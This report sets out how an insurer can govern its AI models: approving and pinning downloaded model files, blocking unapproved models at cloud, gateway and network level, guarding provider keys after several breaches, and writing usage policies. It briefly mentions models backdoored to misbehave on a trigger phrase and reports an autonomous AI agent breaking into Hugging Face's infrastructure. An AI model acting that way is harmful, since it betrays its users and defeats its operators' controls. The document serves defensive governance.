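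Somebody then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* summarises a method from the regulator's 2025 draft. An institution assesses the risk without safeguards and again with them in place, considering at least the AI's impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. A wrong complaint summary could delay a payment, but the insurer relies only lightly on the summaries if handlers also read the letters. If handlers stop reading the letters, the insurer relies more heavily on the summaries, even though the model hasn't changed.

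The person who answers for the result should be the one who accepts the risk. At this insurer, that is the head of claims operations. The security team shouldn't decide alone, because it gets the blame for a breach and little credit for a useful tool. The team requesting the model has the opposite bias. The draft also called for an independent review before deployment. If the insurer refuses a model, it should record why, since another team will probably ask for the same one.

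### Models the insurer downloads and runs itself

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download. If the insurer runs such a model on its own computers, no outside host receives the prompts. But the insurer takes over the host's security work, and it must check that the file is the one the publisher released and is safe to open.

Some model files can run programs on the computer that opens them. Many older ones use pickle, a format in which the programming language Python saves data as instructions for rebuilding it. Python carries out those instructions when it loads the file, and an attacker can add others, such as one that downloads malware. The University of Oxford therefore treats files ending in .pkl, .pt, .pth and .bin as higher risk. It recommends safetensors, a format that stores only the model's numbers and a description of how they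 are arranged, with no instructions to run.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, a public library of models. Each file contained a pickle with a short program near the beginning. Loading the file ran the program, which connected to an outside server and let whoever controlled that server run commands on the victim's computer. The attacker had compressed the files in an unusual way and broken the pickle after the malicious part. Hugging Face's scanner did not flag the files. Python runs a pickle's instructions in order, so it would have run the attacker's program before reaching the broken part and reporting an error.

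Hugging Face removed the models within a day of learning about them and improved the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the technique than an attack on real victims, so the case is a poor guide to how often companies suffer such attacks. It is still good evidence that a clean scan doesn't make a pickle file safe. The insurer should scan files anyway, because scanning takes little effort and catches cruder attacks, but it should refuse pickle files when a safetensors version exists. If it has to use a pickle file, the University of Oxford advises opening it in a sandbox without real credentials or sensitive data. A sandbox with no network access would also have stopped the program in these two files from reaching the attacker.

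A model in safetensors format can still be unsafe. It may come with malicious Python scripts that the user has to run. Somebody may also have trained it to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. No file format prevents either problem, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include the phrase.

An attacker can also use a simpler method, impersonation, by opening an account with a name like a famous company's and uploading an altered copy of its model. The safest way to find the real account is to follow a link from the company's own website. The University of Oxford also suggests checking for verified status and a consistent history, and warns against treating a high download count as evidence of safety. Volunteers often convert popular models to run on ordinary laptops and publish the copies. Most of these are probably harmless, but the insurer then has to assess the volunteer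 as the publisher.

After finding the right account, the insurer should pin the revision. A model's page can change at any time, and each saved state has its own identifier, called a commit hash. Downloading by that identifier gets the same files every time, even if an intruder later takes over the publisher's account and replaces the current ones. Pinning doesn't help if the files were already malicious when the insurer chose them.

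A checksum, a short string calculated from a file's contents, shows whether the file has changed. The insurer calculates the checksum of its download and compares it with the one the publisher lists. If they differ, it should discard the file and download it again. The published checksum has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control, because a checksum on an impostor's page will match the impostor's file.

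The insurer should then store an approved copy on its own servers, have every application load that copy, and recheck the checksum before each installation. The catalogue entry must list the publisher's account, the commit hash, the checksums, the file format and the licence. The stored copy won't receive corrections automatically, so the owner has to watch for security notices.

### What FINOS, Oxford and Singapore's regulator expect

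After publishing observations in 2024, Singapore's regulator consulted on draft guidelines from November 2025 to January 2026 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists 7 October 2027 as the start date for expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and 7 October 2028 for those on life cycle controls and staff capability. The draft placed the AI inventory under risk management systems, and testing, third-party AI and changes to deployed models under life cycle controls.

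| | FINOS | University of Oxford | MAS, 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Models that AI agents can call | Open-source models | All AI in a financial institution |
| Version | Version information and settings | Exact revision, never a general "latest" | Controls on changes to deployed AI |
| Permitted use | Limits on use | Approved use case | An inventory of uses, systems or models, with key attributes |
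| Tests | Left to the organisation's standards | Structured and adversarial tests, with saved results | Tests in proportion to risk, and independent review |
| Responsibility | Left to the organisation's standards | Named owner and review date | Board and senior management, with clear accountability |

The three are mostly complementary. Oxford's checklist is by far the most practical for checking a model file, but it barely covers contracts for hosted models. FINOS names the right risks for hosted models but leaves the organisation to set its own standards. The Singapore draft sets out who should be responsible and what they should assess, but gives engineers little help in choosing a file format. An insurer, even one operating outside Singapore, could reasonably base its governance on the Singapore guidelines and use Oxford's checks for downloads.

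Oxford's checklist tells staff not to proceed unless they can trace where a model came from and what it was trained on. Read literally, this is probably too strict, because it would exclude many of the best-known open-weight models, which come without a full account of their training data. Elsewhere in the checklist, staff need only check whether undisclosed data creates a bias, legal or ethical risk, which is more workable. The insurer could insist on knowing the publisher and the base model, and treat missing information about training data as a reason for more testing and a narrower purpose.

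### When approval is too slow

The most serious practical objection is that people won't wait for approval. If approval takes two months, a team that needs a translation by Friday will use a free chatbot, and the delay will have led it to send its text to a host nobody has checked. How often this happens is uncertain, but long delays are likely. Suppose the insurer receives 40 requests a month and has three assessors, who each work 20 days a month. If every request takes one assessor ten days, they can finish six a month, and after a year 408 requests will be waiting.

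The usual reply is tiered approval, in which the depth of the assessment depends on how sensitive the data is and what happens if the model is wrong. The insurer could use a scheme like this:

| Data | A person checks each answer | Answers take effect without a check |
|---|---|---|
| Public or invented | Use at once after registering | Short check |
| Internal | Short check | Full assessment |
| Customer | Full assessment | Full assessment and senior approval |

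The three assessors have 60 days between them, which is enough if 28 of the 40 requests need only registration (a quarter of a day each), nine need a two-day check and three need the full ten days. The total is then 7 + 18 + 30 = 55 days.

Regulators and industry seem comfortable with this approach. Tan reports that respondents to the Singapore consultation strongly supported guidelines proportionate to risk. Pillar Security's *Unauthorised / Prohibited Component Usage* recommends listing allowed and forbidden components while letting staff experiment in a sandbox. It illustrates the risk with a team that brings an unvetted model from a public marketplace into the project for a live agent. The insurer can let an engineer try almost any model on invented claims, provided the sandbox cannot reach live systems and has a safe way to open files.

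Tiering gives teams a reason to understate risk. A team may describe its data as internal when it includes customers' names, or get quick approval to use a tool on public brochures and later paste in a complaint. The insurer can check a sample of the quick approvals and make them all expire after 90 days, when the owner has to confirm what the tool now does. Low-risk uses can also create a serious risk in combination. If thirty of them depend on one host, an outage there becomes a serious problem that reviewers could not have seen from any single request. The Singapore draft expected institutions to review their combined AI risks periodically, according to Baker McKenzie.

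Tiering still seems clearly better than putting every request through the same queue. To find out whether its process is too slow, the insurer can record how long requests wait and, whenever it finds an unapproved tool, ask whether the user had applied for one. If many had, it should speed up approval before it punishes anyone.

### Withdrawing a model at short notice

A customer can lose the use of a model for reasons unrelated to its quality. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two later disagreed about the contract's terms, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the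 government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

The legal position then changed twice in a month. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled against one designation. The judge also blocked an order for federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and a ban on military contractors doing unrelated business with it, but the Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation made under a different rule. That decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and bar its use for Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

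Under these two rulings, a contractor can't use Claude for Pentagon work but can use it for other customers. A contractor whose catalogue lists each purpose separately could suspend Claude for the Pentagon work within a day and leave its other uses running. A contractor whose catalogue lists Claude only as "approved" would first have to find out who was using it and for what. When the scope of an order is unclear, suspending more than necessary and restoring some uses later is usually sensible, but only if the work can continue without the model.

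The fallback therefore has to suit the reason for withdrawal. A second host of the same model helps if the first host fails or has a breach, but not if a government bans the model's developer or somebody finds a dangerous flaw in the model. For an important service, the insurer should approve a model from another developer in advance and test it with the application's instructions, which may work less well on a model they weren't written for. This roughly doubles the testing, so for complaint summaries it makes more sense to have handlers write them for a few weeks.

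The insurer should let the model's owner or the head of security suspend a catalogue entry alone, at any hour, and require a full assessment before anyone restores it. A mistaken suspension wastes some working time, but waiting for a committee could expose more customer data. After a suspension, somebody must switch each application to its fallback. If the withdrawal is permanent, the insurer should also retire the model as it would an unapproved tool. It should keep the withdrawn entry on file with its dates and the reason, because a customer who disputes a claim two years later may ask which model summarised it and whether the insurer had approved that model at the time.

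## Enforcing the catalogue

Suspending a model in the catalogue doesn't by itself stop anyone from using it. Applications will keep calling the model until software blocks their requests. An organisation can enforce the suspension at four points: the permissions on its cloud accounts, a gateway that holds the provider keys, a filter on outbound traffic, and a model registry, which is an internal store that serves as the only permitted source of downloadable models.

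| Control | What it decides | Information it uses | Cost to users | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud permissions | Whether an account may call or deploy a model on that cloud | Account, model and action, but not the purpose | Errors when a rule is out of date | A test call to an unlisted model succeeds |
| Gateway | Whether to forward a request, and to which host | User, application, model and full text | Some delay, and an outage stops every AI application | The provider bills for usage that the gateway didn't record |
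| Outbound filter | Whether a computer may connect to an address | Computer, address and amount of data, but usually not the model | Some useful websites and tools stop working | A server or laptop can reach a provider directly |
| Model registry | Whether somebody may download a model file | Person, project and exact file | A wait for new models | A scan finds a model that didn't come from the registry |

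The controls depend on each other. Cloud permissions don't stop a developer from calling OpenAI directly, and developers can bypass the gateway or the registry unless the outbound filter blocks the direct route. An insurer that rents all its models through one cloud platform should probably start with cloud permissions, which need no new software. A registry is worthwhile only if the insurer runs models itself.

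### One rule and three requests

A deny-by-default rule refuses everything that the catalogue doesn't permit. In plain pseudocode, the insurer's gateway could apply this one:

```
answer = DENY
entry  = catalogue entry for this exact version on this host

if entry exists
   and entry is not suspended
   and today is no later than the entry's expiry date
   and this application is on the entry's list
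then answer = ALLOW

record the request, the answer and the reason
```

Suppose that on 10 December 2026 the claims application requests heron-3-medium-2026-09-14 on Cloudmoor. The gateway forwards the request because the catalogue has an entry for that model on Cloudmoor, nobody has suspended the entry, it doesn't expire until 1 April 2027, and the claims application is on its list.

A developer then asks for the same version on Ostrand, the cheaper host. The catalogue has no entry for that combination, so the gateway still returns DENY. It would also deny a request for a model released this morning, even though nobody has written a rule about that model.

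Finally, the fraud team's script requests an older version of Heron, whose entry expired on 30 November. The gateway finds the entry but refuses the request because the date check fails. It should record a different reason from the one it records for the developer, because the fraud team needs somebody to review an old entry, while the developer needs a new assessment. The error message should give the reason and the name of a person to ask.

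Automatic expiry can stop legitimate work when a review is late. The insurer therefore sets Heron's expiry date a month after its 1 March review date and sends the owner reminders in between. The insurer must also decide what the gateway does when it can't reach the catalogue. Refusing every request turns a small fault into an outage, but allowing every request gives an attacker a way to switch off the control. Using the last good copy for a few hours is a reasonable compromise, although a new suspension wouldn't take effect during that time.

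### Cloud permissions at AWS, Microsoft and Google

AWS used to make customers switch on each Bedrock model before using it. According to AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*, customers now have automatic access to the serverless models in their region, which AWS runs for them. Anthropic's models still require a one-time form, but one approval can cover every account in an organisation. A company that relied on the old switches to restrict models therefore needs to write access rules instead.

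Identity policies control access within one AWS account. Service control policies apply across the organisation, and an account's administrator can't undo them. AWS recommends denying all models except those on an approved list, because a list of forbidden models needs a new entry whenever an unwanted model comes out.

A rule that blocks unlisted models can miss one of Bedrock's two endpoints, the addresses where applications call models. According to AWS, permissions for the second endpoint use the prefix "bedrock-mantle" and include a separate one for inference, but the example rules in its announcement cover only permissions with the prefix "bedrock". An administrator who copied those examples could leave unlisted models available to anyone with permissions for the second endpoint. AWS's *AmazonBedrockMantleFullAccess*, a ready-made set of those permissions, dates from 4 December 2025,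 so older rules are worth checking.

The second endpoint also lacks Guardrails, AWS's content filters, as AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* shows. The insurer could block all access to that endpoint, but it would lose the built-in web search and any models available only there.

Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* notes that service control policies bind only member accounts, not the management account at the top of an AWS organisation. The insurer therefore shouldn't run AI applications in the management account. Blocking purchases on AWS's marketplace isn't enough either, because customers don't buy models from Amazon, DeepSeek, Mistral AI or Meta there, according to AWS's *Use product ID condition keys to control access*.

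These rules sometimes cause confusing errors. AWS may send a request to another region that has spare capacity. AWS's *How do I resolve the "AccessDeniedException" error* describes how the call can fail if an organisation-wide rule blocks that region. A developer who gets this error may wrongly conclude that the insurer has banned the model.

Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, checks a model when a developer deploys it. An administrator lists approved publishers and models, down to the version, in a built-in policy. The same policy limits which models a developer can include in a model router, which picks a model for each request. To test the policy, Microsoft advises waiting at least 15 minutes, then trying to deploy one unlisted model and one approved model. If the insurer has listed both a publisher and particular versions, it should also try an unlisted model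 from that publisher.

A common mistake is to leave the policy's effect on "Audit", which reports a forbidden deployment but doesn't block it. Audit is useful for a two-week trial because it reveals which applications the rule would break, but somebody has to remember to change the effect to "Deny" afterwards. Model names are case-sensitive, so a typing error can block an approved model. The insurer also has to look for forbidden models that teams deployed before the rule began. These models may take up to 24 hours to appear on the compliance page.

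On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, listing a version may not be enough to keep an application on it. *Control*, a documentation page from the cloud-management software company Turbot, warns that administrators must also switch off automatic upgrades. Otherwise, Azure and Turbot's software may keep changing the version back and forth.

Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models* describes the equivalent rule for Model Garden, Google's library of its own and other companies' models. Until an administrator sets a rule, anyone with access to the platform can use every model. The rule pairs each model with an action, so the insurer can let staff call a model but not tune it (train it further). A separate rule controls whether other companies' models can use web search, which is off by default for projects within an organisation.

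Google's model rule applies to everyone in a project, so the insurer would need separate projects to give developers and claims handlers different models. The rule doesn't cover models in the customer's own Model Registry on the platform. An organisation-wide denial normally overrides a project's permission, but an administrator can make a project's rule override the denial. The insurer should limit who can do this, and check for such overrides before relying on the organisation-wide rule.

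### Blocking a provider, a model or a version

These patterns from AWS's examples cover different amounts:

| What the rule names | AWS pattern | Does it cover a model released tomorrow? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | deepseek.* | Yes, if DeepSeek built it |
| Model family | amazon.nova-* | Yes, if Amazon names it as part of the Nova family |
| Version | anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0 | No |

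Broad patterns are useful in bans but risky in approvals. If the insurer bans DeepSeek by provider, the ban also covers DeepSeek's next model on Bedrock. But if it approves the whole Nova family, staff can use the next Nova model before anyone has tested it. Approvals for real work should therefore name exact versions, although a broad approval may be fine in a sandbox that contains only invented claims.

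Google's rule has no pattern that covers all of a provider's models, so an administrator has to list each model separately, and one policy can hold at most 500 values. An allow list suits this design better than a ban because it excludes every unlisted model.

"Provider" in these rules means the company that built the model, and the rules cover only one cloud. A ban on DeepSeek in Bedrock doesn't stop a developer from calling a DeepSeek model through an aggregator or downloading one. It also doesn't cover other companies' models that are based on DeepSeek's but have different names. If the insurer objects only to sending text to DeepSeek's own servers, using the model on an approved host may be acceptable, but if the objection is to a flaw in the model itself, the ban has to cover every host and every model derived from it.

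### One place to check, one place to rob

A gateway holds the provider keys, and each application has a credential that works only at the gateway. The gateway checks each request and then adds the provider's key. A thief who steals an application's credential is still bound by the gateway's limits on models and spending, and can't use it from outside if only the insurer's network can reach the gateway. The insurer can also suspend a model for every application at once and keep one record of who used it.

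But a thief who breaks into the gateway may get every provider key. Suppose 20 applications each hold a key with a $5,000 cap, and each has a 2% chance of losing its key in a year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

and the expected loss is 20 × 2% × $5,000 = $2,000 a year. If a gateway holds all 20 keys and has a 2% chance of a break-in, theft is much rarer, but a thief can spend $100,000. The expected loss is again $2,000.

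A $20,000 cap on the whole account lowers the gateway's expected loss to $400. It hardly changes the expected loss for separate keys, because at least five would have to leak in the same billing period for the cap to matter. A gateway is a more attractive target than any one application, so its risk may well exceed 2%, but with the account cap that risk would have to reach 10% before the expected losses were equal again. These figures are illustrative and leave out stolen prompts. A gateway that stores full prompts and answers also collects some of the company's most sensitive text in one place, so the insurer should decide how much it needs to keep.

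For an organisation with many applications, a gateway still seems the better choice, provided it has an account-wide cap and staff to maintain it. A company with one or two applications gains less from one and may do better with narrowly limited keys. In either case, gateway users may have to wait for the gateway to support a provider's newest features, and a gateway failure stops otherwise unrelated applications.

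### Making the direct route fail

An outbound filter makes the gateway hard to bypass. It works best on servers, because they connect to a predictable set of systems. The claims server may need only the gateway, the claims database and a few other systems, so the insurer can block every other destination. Cloud customers can also use a private connection, such as the one AWS offers between a customer's private network and Bedrock, so that a server can call models without general internet access.

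Laptops are harder to control because staff need the web. The insurer can block known AI services, but a new service will work until somebody adds it to the blocklist. The filter usually has only the destination's name or address, so it can't distinguish an approved version of a model from an unapproved one on the same service, or a personal account from the company's. Some providers let a company's network label its traffic with the permitted account, and then refuse labelled traffic from any other account.

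The insurer could decrypt staff traffic to see which account and model they are using. This gives much more control, but it exposes private messages and banking sessions to the employer and breaks some programs. For most organisations, it is probably better to decrypt only traffic to AI services, and to tell staff first. A page that explains the block and links to an approved tool will prevent some workarounds.

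A model registry needs the same filter, because engineers can bypass the registry if they can still download models from Hugging Face. JFrog's *Discover and Allow Models* describes a commercial version in which only administrators can allow a model, and they must do so separately for each project. The registry does not control what engineers do with a model after they download it.

Keeping approved copies also protects against problems at the public source. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure in July and gained access to internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models. If the intruder had replaced any, an organisation using its own earlier copies would have had time to investigate.

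### Thefts from tools that hold keys

Evaluation platforms, which test AI applications and record their answers, also hold provider keys because they use models to grade other models. In May 2026, attackers got into an AWS account at one such platform, Braintrust, and probably gained access to keys that customers had stored there. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, Braintrust discovered the intrusion on 4 May after a report of suspicious behaviour and emailed customers the next day. It confirmed that the incident affected one customer, while three others reported suspicious spikes in their AI usage. Braintrust advised all customers to replace the keys.

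Customers couldn't have prevented the break-in, but they could have limited what a thief could do with the keys. A key made only for evaluation, with a low cap and access to one grading model, exposes much less than a key shared with the claims assistant. If the platform can send its requests through the insurer's gateway, the insurer doesn't need to give it a provider key. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Braintrust planned to show when each key changed and who changed it. That would help customers confirm that a key had been replaced, but it wouldn't have stopped this theft.

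Comet, which makes the evaluation platform Opik, lost 29 of its own OpenAI and Anthropic keys between 24 and 26 October 2026. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) draws on Comet's notice of the incident and its change to Opik's code. The intruder used a key from an inactive user account to enter Comet's internal test workspaces, then exploited a flaw in the settings for AI providers. Comet learned of the intrusion from an AI provider. Based on its review of access logs, Comet reported that the intruder did not reach customers' data or keys.

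Comet hasn't explained exactly how the intruder extracted the keys, but its fix suggests a method. Opik hid a saved key from users but sent it to the provider's address. Anyone who could change that address to their own server's might have received the key. Opik now requires users to re-enter the key when they change the address, and restricts which addresses it contacts.

If that was the method, either measure would probably have kept the keys from the intruder. Removing the inactive account would have closed this way in. A gateway could have the same weakness, so the insurer should use a dummy key to test whether someone with an ordinary user's permissions can change a provider address in its own gateway without re-entering the key.

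Running the software in-house isn't automatically safer. Brinsa found that a standard installation of open-source Opik has no login, so anyone who can reach it over the network can act as an administrator. The repaired version requires the key again, but its standard installations leave the address restriction relaxed. An organisation that hosts Opik itself has to restrict access to it and turn on the strict address setting.

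The software underneath a gateway can also be the weak point. LiteLLM, an open-source package that organisations can run as a gateway, lets programs call many providers in the same way. Comet, whose own product depended on LiteLLM, describes an attack on it in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. An attacker compromised the maintainer's publishing credentials and, on 24 March 2026, released two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. LiteLLM had 95 million downloads a month, and several popular agent frameworks included it, so an organisation could be running it without having chosen it.

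A second attack followed in October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that in May LiteLLM had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. It removed the file but didn't cancel the key, a mistake Flare had also found among developers who leaked secrets. An attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code repositories, then released malicious version 1.107.0, which was on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models the credentials could call.

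Many of the 49,000 downloads were probably automatic, so the figure isn't a count of victims, and no affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach. An infection could still have severe consequences. LiteLLM advised users to replace every password and key that the infected computer could reach. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds that the malicious release installed a backdoor, so replacing the keys before cleaning the computer could expose the new ones too.

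Pinning an exact, previously checked version would have kept existing applications from installing any of the three malicious releases automatically. An internal package store that waits a week before accepting new versions would have blocked the October release, because PyPI no longer offered it after two hours. The wait also delays security fixes, so the security team needs a way to admit urgent ones early. An outbound filter on the server might also have stopped the malware from sending credentials to the attacker, unless they went to a destination the filter allowed.

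These incidents show that gateways and evaluation platforms attract thieves. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) describes a further case, in which a breach may have exposed provider keys belonging to 1.4% of OpenCode's users. The incidents don't show that keeping keys in such tools is more dangerous than scattering them across applications, because a company that stores other people's keys has to warn its customers about a theft, whereas a key lost from one developer's script rarely makes the news.

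### Uses that never reach a control

None of the four controls can stop a handler from photographing a claim and giving it to a chatbot on a personal phone. The insurer has to address that through its usage policy, training and an approved tool good enough that people want to use it. The controls also don't cover AI inside a supplier's product, so the insurer has to rely on its contract, which can make the supplier's answers about its AI features binding.

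A permitted request can serve a forbidden purpose. If a handler is allowed to summarise complaints, the gateway can't reliably distinguish a summary for the insurer from one for a relative's lawsuit. Organisations have to rely on managers and the usage policy to deal with this, because a technical rule strict enough to prevent it would also block much ordinary work.

### Exceptions that end on their own

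Some requests deserve an exception. A team may need an unlisted model this week to investigate a fraud, or an expired version for another month while it fixes an application.

The person accountable for any harm should grant the exception, with the security team's agreement. For claims data, that is the head of claims operations. Nobody should approve their own request. At night or during an emergency, the security officer on call could grant a 24-hour exception, and the usual approvers could review the decision the next working day.

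An exception should cover one application, one model on one host, and one class of data. It should also record the reason and any extra safeguard, such as a lower spending cap. Fourteen days is a sensible default length, with a maximum of 30 days and one renewal. If the team still needs the model after that, it should apply for a normal catalogue entry.

An exception's end date should be in the rule itself. With the rule above, an exception is a catalogue entry with an early expiry date, so access stops even if everyone forgets about it. In the cloud, the insurer can put the work in a separate account or project and schedule the removal of its special permission. On AWS, permissions inside the account can't override an organisation-wide service control policy, so somebody has to change the policy or move the account to a group with a different one. After the end date, somebody should try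 a harmless call to confirm that it fails.

Short durations also keep the number of exceptions manageable. At a steady rate,

active exceptions = exceptions granted per month × months each one lasts

If the insurer grants ten exceptions a month and each lasts one month, about ten are active at any time, few enough for one person to review in an afternoon. If each lasts three months, about 30 are active, and if none expires, 120 are active after a year. When several teams request exceptions for the same model, the insurer should assess that model for the catalogue instead of approving the exceptions one by one.

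## Writing a usage policy that staff and insiders cannot easily ignore

A usage policy sets out what people should do where software can't check. Software can enforce much of a model's catalogue entry. For example, the insurer's gateway can confirm that a claims handler is using an approved model, but it can't detect whether the handler compared the summary with the complaint before refusing the claim, or decide what should happen to a handler who didn't.

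Thomson Reuters advises government agencies to define which tools are approved, what data staff may enter, and who is accountable for reviewing AI-assisted work before anyone uses it. The insurer also needs rules on what the tools may be used for and what happens when someone breaks the policy.

| What the policy must settle | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|
| Who may use a model | Trained employees and contractors, each signed in with their own work account |
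| With what data | Only records that their current work requires, up to the data class in the model's catalogue entry |
| For which purposes | The tasks in the entry, done for the insurer. No private business and no help with a relative's claim |
| With what checking | Whoever sends or acts on the output checks it first and answers for it |
| With what consequences | No punishment for an honest mistake reported promptly. Loss of access for repeated carelessness. Disciplinary action for theft or for hiding a leak |

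The rule about checking AI output covers a harm that data controls miss. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 US case, a lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the court imposed sanctions. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) points out that software scanning for confidential data leaving the company would have found nothing wrong.

### Making a vague rule testable

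Suppose the insurer's first draft contains this rule:

> Use AI responsibly and do not share sensitive information.

Two honest handlers could disagree about whether it allows a complaint that mentions a broken wrist, and a manager couldn't show that either had broken it. A better version is longer:

> Claims handlers may use the claims assistant to summarise complaints and claim letters, but must sign in with their own work account. They must not enter bank details or upload medical reports. Before using a summary in a letter or a decision, the handler must compare its dates and amounts with the original and record the check in the claim file. Anyone who enters forbidden data must tell the security desk by the end of the next working day.

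Most of what the policy covers leaves evidence. Sign-in records show which account the handler used, software can search prompts for bank account numbers, and the claim file shows whether the handler recorded a check. A recorded check doesn't prove that the handler read the letter, so a manager should also compare a few summaries with the original letters each month.

Precise rules also let an insurer estimate how much time compliance will take. If a check takes two minutes and handlers produce 2,000 summaries a day, checking them all would take about 67 hours a day, the work of roughly nine people. If the rule covers only summaries used in a letter or a decision, and there are 500 of those a day, the checks would take about 17 hours. An insurer that can't spare those hours should use summaries in fewer letters and decisions, because handlers will ignore a rule they have no time to follow.

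### Passing on the provider's terms

Providers' acceptable-use terms forbid uses such as writing malware or running scams. These terms are normally part of the contract, so they bind the insurer even if nobody in the claims department has read them. Handlers and policyholders usually have no contract with the provider for this service, but if one of them breaks the terms, the provider may suspend the insurer's account.

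The insurer therefore has to turn the provider's terms into its own rules, in the usage policy for employees, in contracts for contractors and in the website's terms of use for customers. Each document should cover the terms that its readers might realistically break. Including the provider's full text would satisfy a lawyer, but few people would read it. Engineers need to know that the provider restricts training other models on its answers. Claims managers need to know if the provider requires a qualified person to review insurance decisions, as some providers do for high-stakes uses. The insurer can tell customers, in one sentence beside the chat box, that the assistant is only for questions about their own policies and claims and that the insurer may withdraw access.

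A model rented through a cloud platform may be subject to the platform's terms as well as the developer's. If they differ, following the stricter terms is usually simpler than teaching staff two sets of rules. Providers revise their terms, so the model's owner should reread them at each review date and update the insurer's rules.

### What well-meaning staff admit to

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that 44% of employees who use AI at work had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies. Canale and Soulis cite this finding. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that the study surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025.

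The researchers asked how often employees had "used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines". Of those who used AI, 13% answered "rarely" and 31% "sometimes" or more often. 48% had uploaded company information to a public AI tool, and 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed. The last figure may be the most useful to policy writers, because a clearer rule could help those people. The survey was anonymous, but the researchers think people may have understated their misuse.

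Microsoft more recently found a higher figure in the UK, where 71% of employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and more than half did so every week, according to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*. Microsoft also reported that 41% gave familiarity from their personal lives as a reason and 28% had no approved option at work. Microsoft has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells approved assistants, but the reasons are plausible and call for different responses. Buying a tool helps people who have no approved one, but people who prefer a familiar chatbot may need to see that the new tool works just as well.

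Staff can also use an approved product through the wrong account. BlackFog (2026), which sells software to prevent data leaks, surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US, and 34% admitted using free versions of tools their company had approved. If the insurer's policy says only "Claude is approved", an employee with a free personal account could reasonably believe they are following it. The policy should name the work account and explain that different terms may apply to the free one.

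Senior staff may be no more careful. *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (Human Resources Director, 2026) cites Teramind's finding that 69% of senior leaders put speed before security when using AI, compared with 37% of frontline staff. But Teramind, which sells monitoring software, describes its study as a survey of 300 security leaders, so it is unclear how it measured either group's attitudes. Whatever the true figures, the insurer should hold its executives to the same rules as other staff, because they handle some of its most sensitive documents.

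### Leaks through approved tools

In November 2026 BlackFog published another survey of 400 people who make IT security decisions at companies with over 500 staff, half of them in the UK and half in the US. Mitchell (2026), in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*, reports that 47% had experienced an exposure of sensitive data through an AI tool. Of those, 77% said a company-approved tool was involved.

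That is about 145 of 188 organisations, or 36% of the whole sample. Even allowing for BlackFog's commercial interest, this is good evidence that approving a tool doesn't make every use of it safe. An employee can paste a forbidden document into an approved tool, or use the tool in a way that nobody assessed. One manager interviewed for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), a study of Australian infrastructure operators, described AI analysis that could reveal a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule.

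The survey doesn't show that approved tools are riskier than unapproved ones, because it doesn't report how much staff used each kind. Suppose each of the 188 organisations had one exposure through one tool, with 145 through approved tools and 43 through unapproved ones. If staff sent 90% of their prompts to approved tools, the unapproved tools would be about 2.7 times as risky per prompt, but if that share were only 60%, the approved tools would be more than twice as risky per prompt.

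Organisations are also more likely to notice a leak through a tool they monitor. The 77% is a share of organisations, although *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools* (Coker, 2026) describes it as a share of incidents. A company with nine leaks through personal accounts and one through its approved assistant could therefore be included in the 77%.

Nearly all the organisations (98%) had a usage policy, but 35% had no technical means of enforcing their written rules about what staff must not enter into prompts. Only 48% could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools. The others would struggle to tell whether staff were following such rules.

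### Whether bans work

Supporters of bans argue that employees can't leak data to a tool they can't use. Samsung allowed ChatGPT, then banned it in 2023. According to Bello and Hastings, three engineers had submitted confidential source code, defect-detection algorithms and a meeting transcript within about twenty days. Opponents reply that people keep using AI but hide it. Thomson Reuters takes this view, and Britain's NCSC expects shadow AI to persist because staff adopt new services faster than employers can assess them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

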